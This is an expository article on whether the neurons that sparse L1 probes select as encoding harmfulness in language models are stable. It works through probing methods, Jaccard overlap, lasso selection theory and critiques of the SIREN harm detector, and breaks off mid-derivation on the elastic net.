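# How stable are the neurons that sparse probes select as encoding harmfulness?

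## What does it mean to say that a neuron encodes harmfulness?

"Safety neurons" are units inside a language model whose values differ between harmful and harmless text. One way to find them is to see which units a sparse probe relies on. A sparse probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell harmful text from harmless text using only a few of the model's internal values.

Researchers already use such lists. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harm detector from one in *LLM Safety From Within*. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used another in *NeST* to decide which part of a model to retrain. Across ten text-only models, they trained an average of 0.4 million parameters, compared with 7.6 billion for full retraining, and cut the success rate of attacks from 44.5% to 1.1%. Other researchers read the lists as explanations of how a model handles danger. If a second run of the same procedure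 returned a different list, the detector might work just as well, but there would be less reason to trust the explanation.

### From text to neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block (also called the MLP) transforms each position on its own.

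The neurons at issue here are the hidden units of the feed-forward block. In its classic form the block computes

update = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual-stream vector at one position, W₁ is a matrix that expands it into a much longer vector, b₁ and b₂ are constants learned in training, σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, and W₂ is a matrix that brings the result back to the original length. One entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation. So every neuron has a row of W₁, which determines what it responds to, and a column of W₂, which determines what it adds to the residual stream when it is active.

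Papers use the word "neuron" for different things, which affects what a list of neurons can mean. Many recent models compute two expansions of h and multiply them entry by entry. Behrouzi and colleagues probe each expansion separately, so their "neuron" is one entry of one of the two. Other papers also use the word for a residual-stream coordinate, a single entry of h. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains how these coordinates differ from feed-forward neurons. The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's behavior if the matrices that read and write it are adjusted to match, so there is no general reason for a single coordinate to mean anything. The function σ breaks this symmetry by acting on each feed-forward neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to have their own meanings.

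When a neuron said to encode harmfulness fires, the text is only more likely to be harmful. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In seven models of the Pythia family, Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that fire on large collections of unrelated phrases, and middle-layer neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as text being Python code. A polysemantic neuron can end up on a list of safety neurons because one of its triggers is common in harmful text.

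### How a probe reads them

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the basic idea: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. The model itself stays frozen. The procedure of Behrouzi and colleagues is typical. They collect harmful prompts from three datasets and an equal number of harmless ones, run the model once on each prompt, and record every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron they keep the highest value in the prompt, on the reasoning that the dangerous part may sit in a few words and that an average would dilute it. This gives one vector a of activations per prompt in each layer. A logistic regression then estimates

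probability of "harmful" = logistic(w·a + b)

where w holds one weight per neuron, b is a constant, and the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a cost that is highest for confident wrong answers. A large positive weight means that a high activation pushes the estimate towards "harmful". Behrouzi and colleagues keep the neurons whose weights stand far above the average for their layer. Their list is short because of this cutoff. Other probes build the shortness into training, through a penalty on the weights or a fixed limit on how many neurons may have any.

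A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of text it is trained on. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. The probe may select a neuron for political content in general if the comparison set contains only names of other people, or a neuron for people if it contains random words. Similarly, the choice of harmless examples determines which neurons a harmfulness probe can select that respond to something other than harm.

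Some published lists of safety neurons are made without probes. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes two other ways to define these neurons. One is to rank neurons by how much their activation on harmful instructions differs between a safety-trained model and its counterpart without safety training. The other is to look for neurons that activate on harmful queries but not on harmless ones. These methods measure different things, so there is no reason to expect their lists to match.

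### What the label "harmful" covers

The labels determine what a probe learns to detect, and they apply to a wide range of text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of moderation models, defines harmfulness differently for user messages and model replies. A user's message is harmful if it raises a potentially harmful topic or tries to draw out an unsafe reply, and a model's reply is harmful if it delivers harmful information or advice. The categories include weapons instructions, self-harm, leaked personal data, copyright violation and "unethical acts", which covers insults and offensive language. A courteous request for a bomb recipe and a rude remark about a neighbor can therefore carry the same label, though they share almost no words. Jiao and colleagues merged seven datasets of prompts and replies under a single harmful-or-safe label for their detector.

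Datasets also differ in what they label harmful. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which a user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In strict mode, the largest version has an F1 score (where 100 is perfect) of 91.4 on the prompts of a dataset called Aegis and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. In loose mode the order reverses, with scores of 76.0 and 81.3. The model is the same in both modes, so most of the reversal must come from how each dataset labels borderline cases. Probes trained on these two datasets therefore have somewhat different targets.

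People also disagree about what is harmful. In *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), three annotators judged 1,725 pairs of prompt and reply on whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful replies and 0.72 for refusals.

Refusal needs its own label because judging a request harmful differs from declining to answer it. Rao and colleagues use the example "How to kill a Python process?", a harmless question that an overcautious model may still refuse. A model can also recognize that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from refusal. A probe's training data can easily hide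 this difference, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. On ordinary examples, a neuron that tracks whether the model will refuse therefore looks much like one that tracks harm.

### Three claims about one neuron

When a probe gives a neuron a large weight, saying that the neuron encodes harmfulness can mean up to three things. The detection claim is that the neuron's activation predicts the harmfulness label on new text. The localization claim is that this particular neuron carries the concept, rather than being one of many interchangeable neurons. The causal claim is that changing the neuron's activation changes the model's behavior in the expected way. For example, setting it to zero would make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

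The detection claim can hold for a neuron when the localization and causal claims fail. In an invented example, neuron 812's activation passes a threshold on 90 of 100 new harmful prompts and 10 of 100 new harmless ones. A rule that uses this neuron alone is therefore right 90% of the time, so the detection claim holds. If we remove neuron 812 from the data and retrain the probe, it picks neuron 2077, which has a nearly identical row of W₁ and is also right 90% of the time. Thirty other neurons would have done as well. The localization claim fails because the probe's choice of neuron 812 over these others had nothing to do with harm. Setting neuron 812 to zero while the model answers requests leaves the replies unchanged, because the neuron's column of W₂ is close to zero and it was adding almost nothing to the residual stream. The causal claim therefore fails too, even though the neuron's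 activation still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones just as well.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a mismatch between what a probe can read and what affects the output in vision models that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the positions that represent the objects, yet replacing the activations there did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though a probe recovered little about the count. These experiments tested positions in the image, not neurons, but a probe can overstate or miss a neuron's role in the same way.

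*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example to explain which claims each kind of evidence supports. If activations in a layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there. If an intervention at that layer changes refusal, the researcher can claim a causal effect under the conditions tested. This does not show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, because other pathways may be able to produce the same effect.

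Papers often blur these steps. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. They classified the claims partly by their verbs and flagged "encodes", though they grant that authors may use it out of habit. *NeuronGuard* (2026), for example, ranks neurons by their weight in a linear classifier. A large positive weight shows that a neuron helps to predict which prompts are unsafe, and the paper infers from this that the neuron is "a primary carrier" of information about safety. This moves from detection to localization in a single inference, even though neuron 812 could also have a large positive weight.

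How much this matters depends on the use. A harm detector needs only the detection claim to be true. Retraining requires that training the chosen neurons can change the model's behavior, and many different lists of neurons might meet that condition. An explanation needs the localization claim and usually the causation claim.

If a small change in the procedure replaces most of the selected neurons and the probe stays as accurate as before, it is hard to maintain that any one list localizes harmfulness. The inference from a stable list to localization is weaker, because a procedure might select neuron 812 every time only because it correlates with the labels slightly better than neuron 2077, which would also work.

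### How much two lists overlap

The usual measure of stability is the Jaccard overlap (or intersection over union), which is the number of neurons that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. It ranges from 0 for lists with no neurons in common to 1 for identical lists. Readers can misinterpret it in two ways.

The first is that it looks harsher than it is. Let two runs each return 100 neurons, 50 of them in common. The lists then contain 150 different neurons between them, and the Jaccard overlap is 50/150, or 0.33, although half of each list reappears in the other. In general, two lists of size k that share s neurons have an overlap of J = s/(2k − s), and solving for the shared fraction gives

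s/k = 2J/(1 + J)

Behrouzi and colleagues report an average overlap of 76.8% between the neurons selected in runs that differ only in the probe's random seed. If two runs select the same number of neurons, that corresponds to about 87% of each run's neurons also being selected in the other.

The second problem pulls the other way, since lists overlap by luck. If each of two random lists holds a fraction p of all neurons, a given neuron is on both with probability p² and on at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is the ratio of the two, which simplifies to

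p/(2 − p)

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove the general version, for random sets of different sizes, in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. They wanted a baseline for comparing which species occur in which places. The chance level is 0.33 for lists that each hold half of all neurons and 0.005 for lists that each hold 1%. An overlap of 0.33 is therefore no evidence of stability in the first case, but about 66 times the chance level in the second, so readers need the size of the lists to interpret a Jaccard overlap.

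The right p depends on which layers the neurons are drawn from. Suppose two lists each hold 1% of a model's neurons, all in the same tenth of the layers, because harm is easiest to read there. Each list then holds 10% of the neurons in those layers, so the chance overlap is 0.053, about ten times the figure for the whole model. Two runs could therefore score well above the whole-model figure while agreeing only on which layers to look in.

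## How does a sparse probe choose its neurons?

A layer with 2,048 neurons contains about 300 trillion different sets of five. Researchers can't train a probe on every set, so they use shortcuts, and the choice of shortcut partly determines which neurons are selected.

### Limiting the number of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues decide in advance how many neurons a probe may use. Their k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights, so a probe with k = 1 predicts the label from a single neuron.

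The quickest ways to pick the k neurons score each neuron separately. One score is the difference between a neuron's average activation on positive examples and its average on negative ones. Another is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Because these scores ignore the other neurons, the k selected can be near copies of one good neuron. Researchers can also train a probe on all the neurons with an L1 penalty, a term added to the training loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, and then rank the neurons by absolute weight. This ranking takes the other neurons into account because training fits all the weights together.

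Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest, and repeats until k remain. Optimal sparse probing, which is practical only for small k, uses an exact algorithm to find a set of k neurons and prove that no other set of that size fits better. Both methods start by discarding neurons whose average activations differ little between the two classes, so the proof covers only the neurons that remain. The proof also applies only to one training sample, and another set that fits that sample almost as well may do better on new data.

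They used these probes to look for more than 100 properties of text in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that in early layers, a few polysemantic neurons together can represent something that none of them represents alone, such as the phrase "social security". Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but properties differed. As models grew, some properties gained a dedicated neuron, others split into finer properties, and many did not change. The number of safety neurons in a small model is therefore a poor guide to the number in a larger one.

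Gurnee and colleagues also use a probe's errors to judge what its neurons respond to. If the probe catches most positive examples but raises many false alarms, its neurons may be polysemantic or may respond to something broader than the label. If it raises few false alarms but misses many positives, they may respond to something narrower. A harmfulness probe would show this second pattern if it relied on a neuron that fires only on requests about weapons.

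### From a penalty to a list

In SIREN, the harm detector that Jiao and colleagues built, a penalty and a threshold determine how many units each layer contributes, instead of a fixed k. *SPIN* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already used this selection rule to classify film reviews and sexist posts.

SIREN runs a text through a frozen language model and records a vector at every token in each layer. For layer l and a text of T tokens, it takes the average:

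x̄ₗ = (xₗ,₁ + xₗ,₂ + … + xₗ,T) / T

Averaging activations across tokens favors units that respond throughout a harmful text over units that respond to a few dangerous words. A unit with an activation of 5 on four tokens of a 100-token prompt and 0 elsewhere has an average of only 0.2. The method of Behrouzi and colleagues, which keeps the highest value, would record a 5.

A separate logistic regression for each layer then learns to predict the label from x̄ₗ. With an L1 penalty, training minimizes

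average cross-entropy + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where d is the number of units in the layer, wⱼ is the weight on unit j and λ is the strength of the penalty. A unit keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty.

To turn the weights into a list, SIREN drops their signs and converts each to a share of the layer's total:

shareⱼ = |wⱼ| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

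It then sorts the units by share and takes them from the top until their shares add up to a threshold, η. Here is the rule applied to six made-up weights, whose absolute values add up to 5.0:

| Unit | Weight | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | −1.3 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| F | −0.1 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

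With η = 0.6 the rule selects A and B, and with η = 0.9 it selects A, B, C and D. Unit B has a negative weight, so a high activation in B pushes the estimate towards "harmless". A list of "safety neurons" made this way includes both units that indicate harm and units that indicate its absence.

Whether a unit is selected also depends on the other units' weights. If A's weight rose from 2.1 to 4.5, A alone would hold 61% of the total, and B would drop off the list at η = 0.6 even though its own weight had not changed. The rule also selects units no matter how badly the probe performs. If a probe were trained on randomly shuffled labels, the rule would still select the units with the largest weights.

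In the last step, SIREN combines the layers by multiplying the selected values from each layer by a weight, based on how well that layer's probe did on validation data, and joining the results into one vector. A small neural network with two or three hidden layers turns this vector into a harmfulness score. The network learns its own weights, so it may make little use of some units that the probes selected.

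### How well the detector works

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on 236,528 examples from seven public datasets, holding out a fifth for validation. WildGuardMix and PKU-SafeRLHF supply 68% of the examples, while OpenAI's moderation dataset supplies 0.6%. If every example counts equally in training, the two large datasets largely determine the probes' weights and therefore which units are selected.

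The SIREN project built detectors that read the activations of frozen language models, called backbones. It built one on each of four backbones and compared it with a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The scores below are macro F1 scores from the project's code repository, CSSLab's *SIREN*. Macro F1 averages the F1 for harmful text and the F1 for harmless text. Each cell gives SIREN's score and then the guard model's.

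| Backbone | Average of seven datasets | OpenAI moderation | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.3 / 81.7 | 90.0 / 75.9 | 86.1 / 89.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 / 70.7 | 92.9 / 67.5 | 86.5 / 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 / 83.4 | 91.2 / 78.3 | 88.3 / 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 / 77.0 | 92.0 / 85.3 | 86.7 / 81.3 |

SIREN beats the guard models on average with every backbone, but it has the advantage of training on the same seven datasets that supply the tests. It can therefore learn how each dataset labels borderline cases, whereas a guard model applies the policy its developers chose. On the two Qwen backbones, SIREN's largest lead is on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where Qwen3Guard's score depends heavily on how it treats "controversial" text. Labeling habits cannot explain all of SIREN's lead, however, since Jiao and colleagues found that it also beat guard models on a set of reasoning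 traces it had not trained on.

The detection claim therefore holds for the selected units as a group and, to a lesser degree, for single layers. Jiao and colleagues tested each layer's probe separately on Qwen3-4B, and the middle layers scored highest. Their peak of about 79 is within about four points of the guard model and about eight points below the full detector.

The best layer can change with the training data. *Agent SIREN Qwen3 4B*, a related guard for AI agents, gives results for six detectors, each trained with a different benchmark left out. Four read layer 24, and the other two read layers 31 and 33.

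### What SIREN counts as a neuron

Jiao and colleagues write that they extract both feed-forward and residual-stream representations, which leaves it unclear what their "neurons" are. Their count of 32,706 features in Llama-3.2-1B suggests that they mean residual-stream dimensions. *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)*, a set of interpretability tools for the instruction-tuned version of this model, lists 16 layers and a residual-stream vector of length 2,048. That makes 32,768 dimensions in total, only 62 more than the reported count. The feed-forward blocks have 8,192 hidden units per layer, or 131,072 in total.

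SIREN's neurons in this model are therefore almost certainly coordinates of a 2,048-entry vector, which could be the layer's output or the update that the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. In either case, they are not the hidden units that "neuron" usually means. For SPIN, by contrast, Jiao and colleagues tried both layer outputs and feed-forward activations and kept whichever worked better, which was feed-forward activations in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

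An L1 penalty depends on the choice of axes, but rotating the residual stream changes only its coordinates, not the model's behavior. Two versions of a model that behave identically but use rotated axes could therefore yield different lists of neurons, and neither list would be more correct. This weakens any claim that SIREN's list shows where the model encodes harmfulness.

If the units are layer outputs, the features selected in neighboring layers may also carry much the same information. For example, coordinate 300 after layer 9 equals coordinate 300 after layer 8 plus whatever layer 9 added, but SIREN counts these as two features.

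### How short the list is, and whether that matters

On Llama-3.2-1B, SIREN selects 571 units (1.75% of the total) with η = 0.6 and 4,214 (12.9%) with η = 0.9, averaging about 36 and 263 units per layer. Jiao and colleagues write in their appendix that thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 keep roughly 10 to 50% of the neurons in each layer. That range and the 1.75% total cannot both be right for this model at η = 0.6, because keeping at least 10% of every layer would make the total at least 10%. The appendix may describe other backbones or other penalty settings.

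The gap affects measurements of stability because the Jaccard overlap expected by chance rises with list size. It is 0.009 when each list holds 1.75% of the units, 0.07 at 12.9%, and 0.33 at 50%.

Selecting fewer units makes the detector smaller and changes its average F1 only slightly. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average F1 is 84.0 with 571 units, 85.8 with 4,214, and 85.7 at η = 1.0, where the rule keeps every unit with a nonzero weight. On Qwen3-0.6B, it is 85.5 at η = 0.6 and 84.9 at η = 1.0.

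Jiao and colleagues go further and conclude that safety-relevant information "is concentrated in a sparse subset of neurons". The experiment shows that 571 units are nearly enough to detect harm, but not that the other 32,135 lack the same information. One could test that by training a detector on only the unselected units. If it also scored about 84, the information would be widespread and the list would be one of many that work.

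A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would also help. Jiao and colleagues made one for SPIN, using GPT2-XL to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With one neuron per layer, accuracy was 93.7% for the probe's choices and 69.9% for random ones. With 100 per layer, it was 94.6% and 91.0%. The probe's choices are clearly better than random ones when the list is very short, but most of this advantage disappears as the list grows. SIREN's lists for Llama-3.2-1B have 36 to 263 units per layer, a range in which random lists did fairly well on film reviews. There is no such comparison for SIREN, so it is unclear how much its accuracy depends on which units are selected.

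### What the "regularization stability" test measures

Jiao and colleagues set the penalty through a parameter, C, trying values of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 and keeping the one with the highest average validation F1 across the datasets. They call C the strength of the penalty, but in scikit-learn, a common library for training such classifiers, C is the inverse of the strength, so a larger C means a weaker penalty.

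C is unlikely to be λ in the formula above. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a probe with all its weights at zero has an average cross-entropy of 0.69. Training minimizes the sum of the cross-entropy and the penalty, so the penalty in the finished probe cannot exceed 0.69. If λ were 100, the absolute weights could add up to at most 0.0069, too little to affect the estimate much unless the activations were very large. Either C is the inverse of the strength, or training sums the cross-entropy over examples instead of averaging it. In the second case, a strength of 100 would be mild, because there are about 189,000 training examples.

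The count of 32,706 may be another sign that the penalty is weak. If it is the number of units selected at η = 1.0, only 62 of the 32,768 weights were zero or too small to affect the running total. The penalty would then have removed almost no units, and η would be the main reason the list is short.

To test "regularization stability", Jiao and colleagues added the values 10, 50 and 2,000 to their search over C. The final F1 changed by less than 0.1 points on both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. They explain that combining layers dilutes any instability in the individual probes, which could plausibly keep the detector's F1 steady. But the test compares the best result from a short list of C values with the best result from a longer one. If both searches selected the same C, the added values had no effect. Even if they selected different values, the probes could have chosen entirely different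 units without changing the F1.

Jiao and colleagues do not report how much the lists of units selected with different penalties overlap. They used one random seed, 42, for all experiments, so the lists can't be compared across seeds either. They also did not change the selected units to see whether the model's behavior changed.

Some of this would be easy to check. The downloadable detector, UofTCSSLab's *SIREN-Qwen3-4B*, comes with a file that lists the selected units in every layer, so another group could retrain the probes with a new seed and compute the Jaccard overlap between the two selections. There may already be a second version of the Qwen3-0.6B detector, because its average F1 is 85.6 in the paper and 85.3 in the code repository, and its scores on individual datasets also differ slightly. If these scores come from separate training runs, the selected neurons may have changed a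 great deal even though the average F1 barely did.

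## Why might an L1 penalty choose different neurons for the same signal?

An L1 penalty depends on the total absolute size of a probe's weights, regardless of which neurons they apply to. If two neurons respond to text in almost the same way, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the probe's penalized loss, so small chance differences in the training data can determine which one it selects. Statisticians developed most of the theory for linear regression, often for selecting genes rather than neurons.

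### Two identical neurons

Suppose that neurons 812 and 2077 have exactly the same activation on every prompt. The probe's predictions then depend only on the sum of their two weights. If the best sum is 0.4, the L1 penalty is 0.4λ, where λ is the penalty strength, whether all the weight is on neuron 812, all of it is on neuron 2077, or it is split between them in any proportion. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, depends on the split. It is 0.16λ with all the weight on one neuron, 0.10λ with a split of 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.08λ, the minimum, with an even split.

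Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that in linear regression with an L1 penalty, every way of splitting the combined weight between identical inputs is equally good, as long as their weights have the same sign. A strictly convex penalty such as L2 always gives them equal weights. So if an L1 probe lists neuron 812 and omits an identical neuron 2077, that isn't evidence that neuron 812 encodes harmfulness any more than neuron 2077 does.

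### Two similar neurons

Real neurons are rarely identical. Two similar neurons are easiest to analyze with the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. Sparse probes usually use logistic regression, where weight on one neuron can replace weight on a correlated one in much the same way.

Scale the label y and the activations a₁ and a₂ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The lasso minimizes

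½ × average of (y − w₁a₁ − w₂a₂)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

Let ρ be the correlation between the two neurons, and let c₁ and c₂ be their correlations with the label. All three are positive, and c₁ is the larger of the last two. If neuron 1 were the only input, ordinary regression would give it a weight of c₁, and the penalty would reduce this to c₁ − λ. The error that remains has a covariance of c₂ − ρ(c₁ − λ) with neuron 2. That covariance is the rate at which a small weight on neuron 2 would reduce the squared-error term, while the penalty would rise at the rate λ. The lasso therefore leaves neuron 2 out when the covariance is no larger than λ, which rearranges to

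c₁ − c₂ ≥ (1 − ρ)(c₁ − λ)

With c₁ = 0.50 and λ = 0.1, the lasso excludes neuron 2 if c₁ exceeds c₂ by at least 0.12 when the neurons' correlation is 0.7, or by at least 0.004 when it is 0.99. If the difference is smaller, the lasso keeps both neurons.

This makes the list unstable if the lead varies enough from sample to sample. Suppose both neurons have the same true correlation with the label, 0.50, and a researcher trains the probe on 500 prompts, half of them harmful. The table assumes activations are roughly normally distributed within each class.

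| Correlation between the neurons | Lead needed to exclude the other | Standard error of the lead | Chance that the lasso keeps only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.029 | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.017 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.0055 | 46% |
| 0.999 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 82% |

At a correlation of 0.7, the lasso almost always keeps both neurons, so the selection is stable. At 0.99, it keeps only neuron 1 in 23% of samples, only neuron 2 in another 23%, and both in the rest, so two independent samples would give different selections about 60% of the time. Stability falls this sharply because the lead one neuron needs for the lasso to drop the other shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, while the standard error of that lead shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − ρ).

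### Many similar neurons

A layer has thousands of neurons, and several moderately similar ones can together do what one near-duplicate does. Suppose that the lasso has already selected k neurons that correlate at ρ with each other and at c, on average, with the label. It leaves out another neuron of the same kind if that neuron's correlation with the label falls short of c by at least

(1 − ρ)(c − λ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

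With ρ = 0.7, c = 0.50 and λ = 0.1, the shortfall needed to exclude another neuron is 0.12 when k = 1, 0.032 when k = 5, 0.016 when k = 10 and 0.008 when k = 20. The standard error of the shortfall is about 0.02 once k reaches 5. Once ten such neurons have been selected, the shortfall needed is smaller than this error, so chance alone can easily determine whether an eleventh is selected.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that 19 of 22 neurons that an L1 probe selected as signs of hallucination correlated above 0.7 with at least one other neuron. If only one other neuron correlated with a selected neuron at 0.7, it would rarely replace that neuron in the probe, but ten such neurons might.

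### When the lasso finds the true set

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, ask when the lasso would select exactly the right inputs if it had unlimited data. They assume that the outcome is a weighted sum of a few relevant inputs plus noise. Their answer is the irrepresentable condition, which requires, for every irrelevant input,

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

Here C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant inputs, C₂₁ contains the correlations between irrelevant and relevant inputs, and sign(β₁) lists the signs of the true weights. One can check the condition for an irrelevant input by predicting it from the relevant inputs with ordinary regression, flipping the sign of each coefficient whose input has a negative true weight, and adding the coefficients. The sum must lie between −1 and 1. Apart from a technicality, the condition is necessary and sufficient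 when the number of inputs is fixed.

They give an example with three inputs. The first two are independent and determine the outcome. The third is irrelevant but equals two-thirds of the first plus two-thirds of the second, plus a little noise. If the true weights are 2 and 3, the total is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, and the condition fails. With 1,000 examples, the lasso selects the irrelevant input first and never drops it as the penalty weakens. If the true weights are −2 and 3, the total is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, and a suitable penalty selects only the first two inputs. The irrelevant input has a correlation of 0.67 with each of the others, so no two inputs look like near-duplicates.

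The condition always holds when only one input is relevant and no other input duplicates it exactly. Even then, the lasso may need a lot of data. If neuron 812 were the only relevant neuron and neuron 2077 correlated with it at 0.99, the lead would exceed the amount needed by only λ(1 − ρ), or 0.001 in the example above. Reducing the standard error to half that margin would take about 60,000 prompts.

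The condition becomes hard to meet as the number of relevant inputs grows. Zhao and Yu show that it holds if every correlation between inputs is smaller than 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant inputs. For ten relevant neurons, this limit is 0.053. The condition can still hold when correlations are larger, so Zhao and Yu also tested how often it held for random correlation matrices. With 256 inputs, it held in 19.5% of draws when 32 inputs were relevant and in none of 1,000 draws when 64 were.

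For harmfulness, the assumption that there is a true set of neurons is doubtful. People assign the labels by reading text, not by adding up a few activations, and many neurons may carry some information about the result. In the discussion printed with Meinshausen and Bühlmann's *Stability Selection* (2010), Christian Hennig objected more generally that in most real problems, no weight in the best linear approximation is exactly zero. He argued that the right selection therefore depends on the consequences of including or omitting inputs with small weights. Those consequences differ between a harm detector and an explanation of the model.

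### Why the random seed should not matter

The instability described so far comes from the data. The random seed should have no separate effect, because an L1 probe minimizes a convex objective, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, exactly one set of weights minimizes the objective, with probability one. This holds for any number of examples and inputs, and for squared error as well as other smooth, strictly convex losses, including the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. Any training run on the same data that reaches the minimum therefore selects the same neurons.

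Two seeds may yield different lists of neurons for three likely reasons. The simplest is that the seed also determines which prompts go into the training set, in which case the difference comes from sampling.

Training may also have stopped before it reached the minimum. Take two neurons with a correlation of 0.99 that both correlate at 0.50 with the label. At the minimum, each has a weight of 0.20 and the loss, including the penalty, is 0.4196. Putting a weight of 0.40 on one and zero on the other raises the loss only to 0.4200. A solver that stops once its steps barely reduce the loss could select either neuron or both, depending on the random order in which it processes weights or examples.

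The last possibility is an exact tie, which can occur when inputs are discrete or when continuous measurements have been processed further. Tibshirani gives an example with five observations and ten inputs in which two algorithms reach the same minimum, but one selects four inputs and the other three. Tied solutions always make identical predictions on the training data, so training accuracy can't distinguish them. Neurons can also tie. If a model's nonlinear function σ turns negative values into zero, two neurons that are active only on the same single prompt become identical after standardization.

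Apart from such ties, if the training data stay fixed and the solver converges, probes trained with two different seeds will always select the same neurons (a Jaccard overlap of 1), even if other neurons would have worked as well.

### Penalty strength, scale and sample size

A stronger penalty makes the lasso more likely to keep only one of two similar neurons, because the lead required for one to exclude the other is proportional to c₁ − λ. In the example with ρ = 0.7, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the required lead from 0.12 to 0.03, about one standard error. For two equally good neurons, this raises the chance that the lasso keeps only one from almost zero to about 30%. Using a stronger penalty to select very few neurons can therefore make the selection less reproducible.

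A weak penalty lets in irrelevant inputs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, showed this using data on vitamin production in bacteria, with 4,088 genes and 115 samples. They kept six genes intact and shuffled the values of the others across samples, which broke any link with the outcome. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, to predict held-out data as well as possible, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. Jiao and colleagues also chose SIREN's penalty by its performance on validation data. That is reasonable for a detector, but this method isn't designed to find the right set of neurons.

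The scale of the activations matters because the penalty applies to the weights. A neuron with activations ten times as large needs a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so it incurs a tenth of the penalty. When two neurons are near-duplicates, a much smaller difference in scale can determine which one the lasso selects. Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.99 and predict the label equally well, but neuron 2077's activations vary 10% more. Its effective penalty is then 0.091 instead of 0.1. This advantage of 0.009 is more than twice what it needs for the lasso to select it and drop neuron 812. Standardizing every neuron removes this advantage, so two studies that differ only in this step could report different lists of neurons.

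An L1-penalized regression with a unique solution can't have more nonzero weights than examples, so a small dataset limits how many neurons the probe can select, regardless of how the model represents harmfulness. A small dataset also makes irrelevant neurons more likely to correlate strongly with the label by chance. Cavus and colleagues passed 348,160 neurons to their probe and had 2,000 questions per dataset before filtering, or about 174 neurons per question. If that many neurons were unrelated to the label and to each other, about 8,800 would still have a correlation with the label above 0.1 in absolute value in a sample of 500 examples, and the largest would be about 0.21.

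SIREN's probes are in a much better position, with about 189,000 training examples and, on Llama-3.2-1B, probably 2,048 units per layer. At that sample size, the standard error of the lead between two units correlated at 0.99 is about 0.0003, far below the lead of 0.004 that one unit needs to exclude the other. Random sampling alone should therefore rarely cause such a pair to swap. But more examples of the same kind do not help when the mix of datasets changes, because the units' true correlations with the label may change too.

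### Elastic net

Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net, which combines both penalties. The L1 part still sets many weights to zero, while the L2 part encourages similar inputs to share weight. If we add (μ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the cost in the two-neuron example, the lead needed to exclude neuron 2 becomes

(1 − ρ/(1 + μ))(c₁ − λ)

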